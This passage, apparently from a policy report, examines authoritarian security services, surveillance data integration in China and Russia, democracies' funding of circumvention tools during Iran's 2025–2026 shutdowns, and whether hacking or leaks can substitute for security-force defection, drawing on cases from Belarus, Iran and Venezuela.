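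Size may also explain part of the pattern. By Greitens's figures, East Germany had one security officer for every 166 people and Taiwan one for every 132, while Iraq had one for every 5,090. The Stasi therefore had about 30 times as many officers per resident as Saddam's services, and would probably have learned more even if it had been badly organised. Cameras and software can give a small service some of the reach that the Stasi needed people for.

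Other scholars questioned how strict the choice is in a discussion of Greitens's book (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*). Risa Brooks pointed out that Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak prevented coups for three decades through a bargain with the army, without dividing the services. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe kept centralised services loyal by having party officials monitor them closely. Brooks also saw a risk of circular reasoning. If a ruler has found another way to prevent coups, a historian may record that the ruler did not fear one, and the case will appear to fit the theory. Joseph Wright objected that nearly all of the dictatorships Greitens studied became democracies peacefully, unlike most dictatorships since 1945.

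Greitens replied that the theory describes tendencies and that a full test would need cross-country data that nobody has yet collected. She had also set out to explain violence against civilians, not how long regimes last. Her findings therefore support the claim that divided services gather less intelligence and kill more civilians, but they don't establish which kind of service keeps a ruler in power longer.

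### Joined data under divided command

When files were on paper, the agency that held a record largely decided who could read it. Software lets several agencies search the same records while each keeps its own commander, budget and weapons. A ruler who fears a coup could therefore keep the services divided and still give them better intelligence.

Greitens's work gives reasons to doubt that this would solve the whole problem. Agents who compete for the ruler's favour would still have reasons to use violence, and rival agencies could keep their best information out of the shared system. Cameras can partly make up for a lack of informers, but they don't record what people say at home. The guardianship dilemma would also reappear in the office that runs the shared system.

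Russia illustrates how rival services can behave under pressure. A leaked document from an unnamed European intelligence service describes a meeting three days after a car bomb killed a Russian general in December 2025. In its account, the chief of the general staff blamed the head of the FSB for failing to protect senior officers, and the FSB chief blamed a lack of money and staff. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin has heightened security and limited travel amid coup fears*, Putin responded by assigning a third body, the Federal Protective Service (FSO), to guard ten more commanders. The document's claims remain allegations, and a European intelligence service has reason to portray the Kremlin as divided.

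China has a different compromise, which the political scientist Minxin Pei calls "distributed surveillance". In the interview *China's Sentinel State* (Parete 2024), Pei explains that a single agency like the Stasi could threaten the Communist Party, so the party spreads the work across several security agencies and many civilians. In another interview, *The Sentinel State* (Kuo 2024), he estimates that China's domestic secret police have about 100,000 agents. At the Stasi's ratio of agents to population, they would have 8.4 million.

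In China, party committees for political and legal affairs coordinate the security agencies at every level of government. Pei says no other dictatorship has had such a bureaucracy. Although China has many security services, by Greitens's definition they are more like East Germany's than Iraq's because they have a coordinating authority. The committees' role also resembles the monitoring that Brooks described in Eastern Europe.

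This arrangement also affects how well China protects its cameras. Only the police have access to Skynet, Pei told Kuo, while local party committees run Sharp Eyes, and local governments, businesses and housing estates build and pay for many of its parts. Pei thinks Sharp Eyes may be less secure. Dividing the work prevents any one security chief from controlling all the cameras, but it gives outsiders more weak points to attack.

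### The effort to join China's police records

China has been trying for years to join its police records. Human Rights Watch (2017) described a programme called Police Cloud and an ambition to connect databases across departments, levels of government and private companies. According to NetAskari, the 2018 Tsinghua handbook proposed giving each person a single code, computed from several identifiers, so that the police could follow even someone without a national identity number.

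The work is still unfinished. In March 2024 provinces and cities were calling for a centralised system, according to The Star (2024). A pilot project in Lanzhou connected 494 cameras to a single command room, but they covered only the area around one housing compound. In 2025 a district police bureau in Shanghai awarded a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System", DW reports. If every district buys its own, the country may end up with many systems that are each integrated internally but don't connect to one another.

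Officials are a bigger obstacle to data sharing than technology is. When China issued new rules on sharing government data in June 2025, the Ministry of Justice said that offices were unwilling, afraid or unable to share. China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System* explains that departments collected the same information twice, used incompatible standards and kept incomplete or outdated records. It infers that the party considers a decade of effort insufficient. The rules cover government data in general, so police bureaus may share more or less than other offices.

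Chen and Greitens (2022), in *Information capacity and social order*, found that the local platforms meant to connect these "information islands" help local governments defuse protests and hold their own officials to account. That accountability may explain some of the reluctance to connect them, because a county official whose figures don't match another department's has good reason to keep the two sets of figures apart.

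The Chinese government prefers a "physically distributed but logically centralized" design, in which each office keeps its data on its own machines, while a central catalogue and common rules let others find and use it. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that a plan issued in June 2026 applies this principle to AI training data in 19 sectors, including public security. State-supervised data exchanges verify participants and log each transaction.

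If the police searched their records this way, an attacker who stole or wrecked one office's server would affect only that office's files. But someone who stole a login with nationwide search rights could still look up almost anyone, and the catalogue would show them where to find the most useful records. Security would therefore depend more on what each login can access than on where the machines are.

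IJOP is the best-documented integrated system, but it may not be connected to systems outside Xinjiang. When it loses track of somebody's phone or identity card, it sends an officer to find out why, and one of the reasons the officer can select is that the person has left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasons that a system connected to its counterparts elsewhere would already have this information. Within Xinjiang, IJOP combines records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and checkpoint crossings with officials' notes from home visits. In theory, a single breach could expose all of this data about millions of people. Outsiders know very little about how securely the authorities store the data or whether they ever delete it.

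### Fragmented systems can serve repression too

Dividing data doesn't necessarily protect the people it describes. Sania and colleagues compare six systems and rate IJOP and the Moscow metro's face-recognition system, Sfera, as the most centralised. Sfera officially began as a way for passengers to pay their fares. By 2022 it had reportedly helped police detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests, and people with a record of protesting said that officers arrested them ahead of big holidays, before any protest had begun.

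The most fragmented system is in the United States, where Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations, which own the footage they collect. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities. No single body is responsible for the network, so nobody can easily stop misuse or dismantle it. Informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws. Sania and colleagues conclude that centralised systems escape oversight because powerful institutions control them, and that fragmented systems escape it because responsibility is spread so widely.

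The comparison defines centralisation by both how much control the government's leaders have and how many data sources the system connects, so it can't show what happens when a ruler joins the data but divides the command. It also examines how systems enable repression, not how often outsiders break into them, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of a system's design from that of its country. It does show that a government can't make a system harmless just by breaking it up. A dictator could still join the fragments when needed by ordering local offices to answer a search, without running a permanent central store.

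### Access controls and the people who escape them

Engineers can limit how many profiles each user of a joined system can open. If an officer may open only 50 a day, copying a million would take about 55 years. The limit makes mass theft through one login impractical, but it hardly slows a spy who wants ten particular files, and it doesn't stop an administrator who can copy the database directly.

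Two-person approval means that a corrupt officer needs an accomplice. If one officer in 100 would misuse the system, two chosen at random would both do so only once in 10,000 cases. But an officer's superior isn't chosen at random, and may have ordered the search or shared the bribe. Approval also becomes a formality when there are too many requests. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts using Lavender, a system that recommended people in Gaza as military targets, spent about 20 seconds on each one and checked only that the target was male. IJOP's rule that a superior must approve access to a full profile could fail in the same way, and outsiders don't know how often superiors refuse.

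A log of who searched for what can deter officers from misusing the data and help investigators after a leak. American police have to enter a reason when they search Flock's data, but many enter reasons too vague for auditors to tell whether the search was proper. Someone independent of the officers recorded in the log also has to review it. China's 2021 privacy law imposes obligations on the police but gives them broad exemptions, and MERICS notes that it leaves higher authorities to correct state bodies that break it.

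Logs are also valuable to attackers. A list of recent searches shows whom the police suspect, so a foreign spy who could read it would know when to leave the country. The ruler's own searches would be the most sensitive, because they might reveal which minister or general was about to lose office. A ruler therefore has reason to search without leaving a record, or to have a trusted aide run the search.

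Rulers also have reasons to keep favourites out of the files. A favourite's records could help a blackmailer, a foreign assassin or a rival, and might show where the favourite's money came from. Russia has gone furthest in writing such exceptions into law. Sania and colleagues report that the limits in its 2022 law on biometric data don't apply to intelligence, national security or law enforcement. The Moscow Times reports that Putin put the FSO in charge of protecting the personal data of senior officials and their families. The independent news site Meduza explained that the FSO could demand the removal of such information from public view by every state agency. By 2021 the national property registry was blocking access to records of assets owned by prominent officials' relatives, according to RFE/RL (2021).

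Those measures mainly restrict what the public can see. A government bill described by Cimpanu, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, would go further by letting the military, police and intelligence agencies edit, anonymise or delete data on certain groups, presumably their own staff. The president would decide which groups qualified. This could protect undercover officers from hackers like the Belarusian Cyber Partisans.

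A spy who stole copies of the database before and after some records were deleted could compare them to see whose were missing and identify people worth watching. Anyone who took over an account with editing rights could also remove a foreign agent's border crossings or add false ones to a loyal general's record. If the ruler had exempted that account from logging, investigators might never learn who made the change.

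## What democracies do to weaken foreign repression systems

For about twenty years, democracies have openly paid to help people get messages past enforcement systems. A person in Tehran who wants to send out a video of the police, for example, can use this help without breaking into the system. Democracies have also used hacking and sanctions against repression systems, and Israel has bombed a prison and security headquarters in Iran.

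### The tools and who pays for them

The United States has spent the most on internet freedom. It spent well over $500 million in a decade, including $94 million in 2024, according to Down (2026) in *US funding for global internet freedom ‘effectively gutted’*. DGAP's *Trump's Reshuffling US Foreign Aid Endangers Internet Freedom* gives a recent total of about $270 million for State Department and foreign-aid programmes. This is higher than the $94 million, probably because it also includes training, research and campaigns against repressive laws.

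Roughly half of the money Down counted goes through the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that American law names as a recipient. The Fund supports several circumvention tools, including Tor and Psiphon. Tor sends a user's traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, so that no single computer can reveal both who the user is and which site they are visiting. Its Snowflake feature lets people in free countries turn a browser tab into a temporary entrance to Tor, so censors have to block a constantly changing set of addresses. Psiphon runs its own servers and tries different ways of disguising traffic until a connection works.

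The Fund claims that more than two billion people use technology it has supported, but most of them probably aren't evading a censor. The Fund helped pay for the encryption method that WhatsApp later adopted, and WhatsApp's users alone would account for a number that large.

European programmes are smaller and less focused on censorship. The European Commission's Next Generation Internet initiative pays for open-source software of many kinds. One of its funds awarded 47 grants in October 2026, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *47 Open source projects receive NLnet grants to boost digital autonomy* (2026). These grants normally range from €5,000 to €50,000, so the round probably cost less than €2.4 million. Private foundations also contribute. *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees* (Afonso, 2026) lists 14 nonprofits that will share $3.85 million over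 two years, or about $275,000 each.

### The fight over the Open Technology Fund

Congress set aside at least $43.5 million for internet freedom in 2024 and kept the same level for 2025, according to the Open Technology Fund's *Complaint* (2025). In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media, which distributes this money, cancelled the Fund's grant. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake* describes the Fund's lawsuit over the cancellation. The agency withdrew the cancellation within two weeks but then withheld the payments for April, May and June. In June and again in November, Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to pay, and in March 2026 he ruled for the Fund. The agency dropped its appeal in April. In July both sides told the court that the Fund had received all its money for 2025, nearly ten months after that budget year ended. As of 30 July, the judge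 had not entered a final judgment.

The Open Technology Fund could support almost nothing new. By October 2025 it had received more than 1,030 applications and financed none of them, according to its *Plaintiff's Motion for Further Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2025). It also stopped giving emergency help to people under digital attack by authoritarian states.

Other American funding stopped too. The State Department's main granting office for this work issued no grants in 2025, Down reports. The department told Down that it was "reviewing and realigning" its aid. Days after Israel attacked Iran that June, NetFreedom Pioneers, a nonprofit that supplies satellite internet to Iranians, urgently asked the department to restore its funding. More than a week later it had no grant, according to Atwood, Hansler and Lyngaas of CNN. Congress had authorised $15 million a year for the Fund's work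 on Iran in 2025 and 2026, but an authorisation only permits spending. In January 2026, four senators warned in the U.S. Senate's *Internet Freedom in Iran* (2026) that many providers of these tools faced closure.

Late payment does lasting damage because circumvention tools, like firewalls, become less effective when nobody pays to update them.

### What worked during Iran's shutdowns

Iran cut its people off three times in a year, which gives an unusually good test of these tools.

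| Period | International traffic | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| War of June 2025 | Down about 90% | Psiphon for nearly 1.5 million people; other tools slowly |
| 8–18 January 2026 | Near zero | Satellite terminals; phone-to-phone messages |
| Late January to February 2026 | At first a quarter of the earlier level, then 58.9% on 12 February | Approved sites, Tor, some VPNs |
| 28 February to 26 May 2026 | About 1% for much of the time | Shared satellite connections; messages through servers inside Iran |

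In June 2025 Iranian authorities kept some international connections open for their own offices and essential services, and the circumvention tool Psiphon found those gaps. Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), which pools data from toolmakers and network monitors, reports that Psiphon kept about a third of its usual users online at the height of the shutdown. But user counts overstate how much access people had. For Lantern, another such tool, the data reaching each device fell from 0.24 GB on 12 June to 0.01 GB on 20 June, enough for text messages but hardly for video.

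Circumvention tools did much worse in January 2026. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that no tool relying on ordinary connections could work, though *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (Filterwatch, 2026) mentions minor successes for a few of them. In the first days the government shut down even its own domestic network and many telephones. It then began to restore service using an *allowlist*, which blocks everything except approved services. Adding Psiphon servers can delay a censor who blocks only known addresses and has to find each new server, but it doesn't help against an allowlist, which already blocks them.

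Iran's domestic network also weakens an older defence against blocking. Makers of circumvention tools used to hide their traffic inside big foreign cloud services, expecting that a government wouldn't block services its own businesses needed. Businesses that run on the domestic network need those services less, so the government can block them with less disruption.

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) relies on volunteers who run an app that tests which services they can reach. Almost nobody in Iran could send it results during the blackout. Its later tests showed that Tor worked, but WhatsApp was blocked and Psiphon was still blocked. Yet TechRadar's *'Iranians are resilient; they always find ways to speak'* reports up to 26 million connections a day from Iran through Conduit, a version of Psiphon that passes traffic through volunteers' devices. Both findings may be right,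 because OONI's test may not cover that route. One user can also make many connections. If each user connected ten times a day, 26 million connections would mean 2.6 million users.

Recovery figures also need careful reading. When Iran's wartime blackout ended in May, some monitors reported that network capacity had recovered to 86% of its earlier level. Actual international traffic had reached only about 60%, according to Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026 New Hybrid Model of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026).

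Aceto and colleagues point out that most organisations that measure internet shutdowns are American or depend on American money. The Open Technology Fund has financed one of the main ones, at Georgia Tech. Cutting the Fund therefore threatens both the tools and some of the evidence about whether they work.

### Satellite terminals

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, bypasses the state's gateways because its terminals exchange data directly with satellites. Aceto and colleagues report that civil rights groups have helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into Iran since 2022. In January, SpaceX waived its fees there. The authorities jammed the signal, and users in some areas lost up to 80% of their data at times, while others noticed little disruption.

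In October Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads Iran's National Cyberspace Centre, claimed complete success in disabling Starlink terminals in January, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). That can't be right, because Filterwatch describes volunteers who used Starlink to connect thousands of people during the blackout.

The American government then began sending terminals itself. It bought nearly 7,000 and smuggled in about 6,000 after the January crackdown, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima as *U.S. Smuggled Thousands of Starlink Terminals Into Iran After Protest Crackdown*. Officials took some of the money from other internet-freedom work in Iran. If 20 people used each terminal, the 6,000 would reach 120,000 people, less than a tenth of the number Psiphon connected in June 2025. But Psiphon connected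 almost no one during the January blackout. It would make sense to fund both, but officials were choosing between them while the Open Technology Fund waited for its money.

Iranian police said in August that they had seized 997 terminals and detained 163 people in four months, according to TRT Haber's *İran polisi*. The seized terminals are less than 2% of the estimated number in the country. The arrests presumably deter far more people than the police detain.

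Depending on one company is also risky. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink switched off in part of Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. Another risk is that anyone who holds a terminal can use it. A Washington Post report alleged in November 2026 that Iran's own military had used Starlink after American forces disrupted its other communications. Iran's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but its spokesman called captured terminals a lawful "spoil", according to Naharnet's *Iran calls seized Starlink devices 'spoils of war'* (2026).

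### Myanmar, and a test in Beijing

Myanmar's military government has blocked Facebook since its coup in 2021, so people there need a VPN to reach one of the country's main sources of news. In late May 2024 the government began blocking the most popular VPNs too, using equipment from Geedge. A January 2025 law made it a crime to provide a VPN service without permission. The campaign group Access Now counted 85 internet shutdowns in Myanmar in 2024, more than in any other country.

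Standard tests miss much of this blocking. Sheffey and colleagues took web addresses from the Geedge leak, and 3,131 of them were blocked in Myanmar. Only 143 of those were on the lists that researchers normally use. The leak also contains lists of VPN servers and Psiphon addresses, which help toolmakers see what the censors know about their tools. There are no detailed user numbers for Myanmar like those for Iran, so it is hard to say how many people still get past the blocking.

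Starlink also served resistance groups and hospitals in areas of Myanmar that the military had cut off. Criminals used it in scam centres, and in October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected centres.

These figures measure access, not what people do with it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Yuyu Chen and David Yang, 2019) describes the best-known experiment on how people use that access. Chen and Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free tools to reach the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. Another group received both the tools and small rewards for answering quizzes about stories in the foreign press. These students began reading foreign news and kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They became more sceptical of the government,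 and more of them said they planned to leave China. They passed little of what they learned to their roommates.

Access therefore made much difference only when people also had a reason to look for news, which a crisis can supply. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in 2018 that when China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users who had shown no interest in politics downloaded VPNs to get their photographs back. These users then came across political material that had been blocked for years. Iranians in January 2026 looked for news without being prompted by a quiz, so the Beijing result probably understates demand during an uprising and is a better guide to what a free VPN achieves in a quiet year.

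### Hacking, bombing and sanctions

Few publicly known operations by democracies have attacked a police system to protect the people it monitors. The spying through Tehran's cameras and the raid on Caracas were meant to find leaders. Israel's attack on Iranian cash machines, however, disrupted the Basij militia's pay. In June 2025, Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group that many researchers link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah because the bank financed Iran's military. Ordinary customers also lost access to their accounts.

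On 23 June 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed headquarters of the Basij and the Revolutionary Guard's internal security forces, as well as Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel's defence minister described the targets as organs of government repression. Iran said about 80 people died at Evin, including prisoners, visiting relatives and staff. Human Rights Watch found no evident military target in the prison and called the attack an apparent war crime. Guards moved the surviving prisoners to other jails, where conditions were worse. In the 2026 war Israel again bombed police and Basij bases.

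These attacks differ in kind from paying for Tor, even when the same governments justify both as help for the Iranian people. A circumvention tool only carries messages, while the strikes killed people as part of a war with other aims, including destroying Iran's nuclear programme. The strikes also gave the government a reason to cut communications. It imposed the shutdown of June 2025 during one war, citing Israeli cyberattacks, and the 88-day blackout at the start of the next. These shutdowns left the Iranians whom the strikes were supposed to help with fewer ways to organise.

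Sanctions are slower and kill no one directly. In 2019 the United States required its companies to get a licence before selling technology to eight Chinese firms, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, over repression in Xinjiang. Both still sell cameras around the world. Sanctions worked faster on Sandvine, the Canadian company that Geedge had replaced in Pakistan. The United States imposed trade restrictions on Sandvine in February 2024 for helping Egypt's government censor the web, and lifted them that October after the company promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries. Sandvine needed American suppliers and Western customers, whereas a firm like Geedge sells mainly to governments that don't mind the sanctions.

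### Whose airwaves, and whose risk

Iran has a real legal argument against Starlink, because international radio rules require a satellite company to have a country's permission before it serves users there. In 2024 a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that oversees those rules, sided with Iran and pressed the United States and Norway, which had registered the network, to have the terminals in Iran disabled. *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), an article on an Iranian opposition group's website, reports that Iran summoned Norway's ambassador on 4 October 2026. *Starlink* (2026), from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, calls the network a threat to national sovereignty and economic security.

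Supporters reply that Iran has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers". The treaty allows restrictions for national security only when they are necessary, and cutting off a whole nation while security forces shoot demonstrators is hard to defend on that ground. This counters Iran's claim that it may silence its people, but it doesn't clearly entitle another state to smuggle in equipment. Providing software that anyone may download is much easier to justify.

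In Iran, possessing a terminal can bring up to two years in prison and importing one up to five, and a court can impose the death penalty if it links the offence to espionage, according to Kanchwala, in *Iran Calls Starlink A 'Tool Of War'*. Suppliers answer that Iranians choose to take this risk. That distinguishes them from the prisoners in Evin, who had no choice about the bombs. But users can only choose well if they know what they are getting. In January, Iranians downloaded Noghteha, a phone-to-phone messaging app, more than 72,000 times in three days, although its code was secret and nobody outside the project had audited its security.

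Foreign help also gives a government evidence for calling its opponents foreign agents. In November 2026 Press TV's *Iran dismantles terrorist cells in Kordestan, seizes 70 Starlink devices* (2026) reported the seizure of the terminals alongside the arrest of nine alleged militants. In Combs's *US 'sneaked Starlink devices into Iran during internet blackout'* (2026), Farzaneh Badiei, an internet-governance analyst who grew up in Iran, warned that news of the American smuggling would affect how Iranian officials saw Starlink users. American politicians make the accusation easier. The four senators described the Iranian people as a source of pressure on the regime and asked the government to help them alongside "maximum pressure". American law gives the Open Technology Fund the task of preserving the American government's technological advantage over authoritarian governments. In September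 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a Starlink terminal at the United Nations.

Iran would call its opponents spies even without smuggled terminals, as it did long before they arrived, but a photograph of American equipment may persuade people who would otherwise have dismissed the accusation. Funding open-source tools does less harm in this respect, because the Fund publishes what it supports and anyone can inspect the code.

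### Reprisals and lost sources

Governments that attack another state's police systems invite attacks on their own, but Albania's experience suggests that restraint offers limited protection. Albania shelters members of an exiled Iranian opposition group and had not attacked Iran's police. In July 2022, Iranian hackers disabled many of its government services. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in September, and days later hackers hit the computer system its police use at the borders. This suggests that a country should secure its own cameras and police records before it helps another country's dissidents, and especially before it hacks that country's police.

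Intelligence services have a further objection, because disabling a system stops them from reading it. In 2008 the American military shut down an online forum for extremists that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to gather intelligence, the Washington Post reported in 2010. The military feared that militants were using the forum to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, but the CIA lost a source it wanted to keep. A service reading a secret police force's files would face the same dispute with anyone who wanted to wipe them. Its opponents could answer that the intelligence does little for the people in the files if nobody warns them.

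Destroying police files can also hurt prisoners' families. If the hacker behind the Xinjiang Police Files had wiped the computers instead of copying their files, the police might have lost track of some suspects, but the families of missing Uyghurs would have had no leaked files to search for their relatives.

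## Whether technical subversion can replace mass defection

Outsiders have read, exposed and disabled parts of several enforcement systems, but most dictators lose power to people close to them. Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign interventions 16. A coup needs soldiers or officials who turn on the ruler, and an uprising usually needs soldiers who won't stop it. Technical subversion that brought down a regime while its police and army still obeyed would be something new.

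### How regimes end

Removing a ruler often leaves the regime in place. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. A regime ends when a different group takes control or when insiders rewrite those rules. By this definition, Iran had only two regimes between 1925 and 2010. The monarchy lasted until 1979, and the Islamic Republic then survived the death of its founder, Ruhollah Khomeini.

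The data cover 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Democracy followed less than one time in five when a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion forced a regime out, compared with nearly three times in four when the regime lost an election or insiders changed the rules. Geddes and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between the countries, so force may not explain the gap. Their figures also stop in 2010, before police made much use of AI.

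### Protest movements and disobedient soldiers

The best-known evidence on defection comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or free a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

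Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when the security forces defected. Stephan and Chenoweth counted as defection only large, systematic breakdowns in the execution of orders, so a few dozen police resignations would not qualify. Soldiers also abandon governments that already look doomed, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it.

Other researchers have questioned how peaceful the successful campaigns were. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. In Egypt in 2011, a movement that most people remember as nonviolent also attacked police stations. Another gap matters more for surveillance, because the data on campaigns include only those that grew large, so a movement whose organisers the police arrested in the first week would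 not appear.

Protest movements have since become less successful. Around 70% of major nonviolent movements succeeded in the 1990s but only about 30% between 2010 and 2017, according to Erica Chenoweth's figures in Sojourners' *Why Today’s Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*. Just 8% of violent revolutions have succeeded since 2010, Peace Magazine reports. Nonviolent movements that specifically demand democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010, according to figures from Chenoweth's research group at Harvard in the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*.

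Waging Nonviolence (2017) summarises several explanations that Chenoweth suggests for the decline. Governments have become better at keeping their security forces from defecting, and they infiltrate and divide movements. Movements have become smaller, have less training in strategy, and more often include people who fight or destroy property. Surveillance could contribute to several of these problems, but AI can't explain the start of the decline, because few police forces had working face recognition in 2010.

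### Chinese police, AI and the weather

The strongest statistical evidence that AI helps a ruler comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for face-recognition AI. When unrest broke out in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, its police bought more AI in the following three months.

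It is hard to tell whether the AI worked, because police buy it where people are already restless, and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police purchases can't affect. They used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measurements for combinations that predicted unrest, such as thunder in a prefecture while people were protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

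Unrest-prone weather raised unrest less where police had more AI. The units below are *standard deviations*, which are based on how much a quantity typically varies. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, one extra unit of unrest-prone weather raised unrest by 0.92 units. With one more unit of police AI, the same weather raised it by 0.69 units, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras had no clear effect without AI, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought. This makes it less likely that the prefectures with police AI were calmer just because they had richer or more modern governments.

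The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Also, only the weather was random, so police departments that bought a lot of AI may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

*AI-tocracy* also offers little evidence about a crisis. An average prefecture had about 2.4 recorded incidents every three months, and only a quarter of these were protests. Software that identifies 50 organisers may well prevent a march of 500 people, but that doesn't show what the software would do if half a million were already in the streets and soldiers were hesitating. Beraja and colleagues did not measure whether police obeyed orders, and they state that they don't think AI is the main reason for China's stability.

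They also found that police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers a year after buying face-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The software seems to have begun replacing people on patrol.

### Belarus

In August 2020, some Belarusian police officers resigned over the violence against protesters, and several of them later helped the Cyber Partisans. But the riot police and the army kept obeying orders. Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had formed a police reserve to help Alexander Lukashenko if necessary.

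The hacks came too late to influence officers at the height of the crisis. The Cyber Partisans broke into the interior ministry's databases in the summer of 2021, after the big demonstrations had ended. By then an officer who walked out would have done so alone. In January 2025 the authorities declared Lukashenko the winner of another election, with nearly 87% of the vote.

Belarus therefore shows that a regime can survive years of exposure. It is weaker evidence about how the same files would have affected events in August 2020, when hundreds of thousands of people were marching and some officers were already quitting.

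### Iran

Iran's security forces put down the uprising of January 2026 by shooting people. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) names the Revolutionary Guards, their Basij battalions, the police and plain-clothes agents among the forces involved, and says the worst massacres took place on 8 and 9 January. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that foreign Shia militias took part. By mid-month the protests had almost stopped. The British Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) found only one recorded protest between 14 and 28 January.

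According to the Wikipedia article *2026 Iran massacres*, the government put the death toll at 3,117, while the US-based organisation HRANA had verified 7,007 deaths by February and was investigating more than 11,000 others. Some press estimates exceed 30,000.

Few reports describe soldiers refusing to shoot. *Reactions to the 2025–2026 Iranian protests*, also from Wikipedia, mentions one member of the armed forces who was reportedly sentenced to death for refusing. Other refusals may have gone unreported, particularly during a communications blackout. But thousands of people died within two days, so refusals can't have been common enough to stop the killing.

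Seven weeks later, Israel and the United States killed Ali Khamenei in a strike, reportedly with help from hacked cameras in Tehran. His son Mojtaba became supreme leader within about a week, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall 2026). Mojtaba was injured in the same strike and has not appeared in public since, communicating through letters and deputies.

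Analysts disagree about how much power Mojtaba Khamenei has. *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reports that in August, former Iranian and Israeli intelligence officials thought the Revolutionary Guards might now dominate the most important decisions. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) argues that Khamenei is consolidating his position. In August, he put Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. On 30 November, Rezaei appeared on CNN in uniform to present Iran's conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz.

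If the Guards have replaced the clergy as the group that chooses leaders, Geddes and colleagues might count this as a new regime in a future version of their data. It would still be an autocracy, run by the men whose forces fired on the crowds in January.

### Venezuela

Nicolás Maduro boasted in September 2025 that China had given him a phone the Americans couldn't hack. The phone's security apparently didn't matter, because the CIA had a spy among the people around him and a team in the country tracking his movements, according to Just Security's *U.S. Intelligence in a Post-Maduro Venezuela* (2026). The raid that captured him on 3 January 2026 involved more than 150 aircraft, and Cuba said 32 members of its armed forces and intelligence services died in it.

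The government he had led stayed in power. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and reportedly had the head of presidential security arrested. She replaced him with a general responsible for brutal crackdowns on protesters in 2014. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed the generals among the main holders of power in October.

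On 29 October, Rodríguez promised elections but ruled out holding them soon, according to Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026). La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) reports that the return of the opposition leader María Corina Machado had made the question more urgent. In November, Rodríguez told The New Yorker that she didn't know whether she would run, according to *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (Mann, 2026).

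| Country | Ruler | Regime | Police and army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Stayed in power | Survived | Some officers resigned; most obeyed |
| Iran | Killed in February 2026 | Survived under his son | Fired on protesters in January; stayed in place under the new leader |
| Venezuela | Captured in January 2026 | Survived under his vice-president | Failed to stop the raid; generals kept much of their power |

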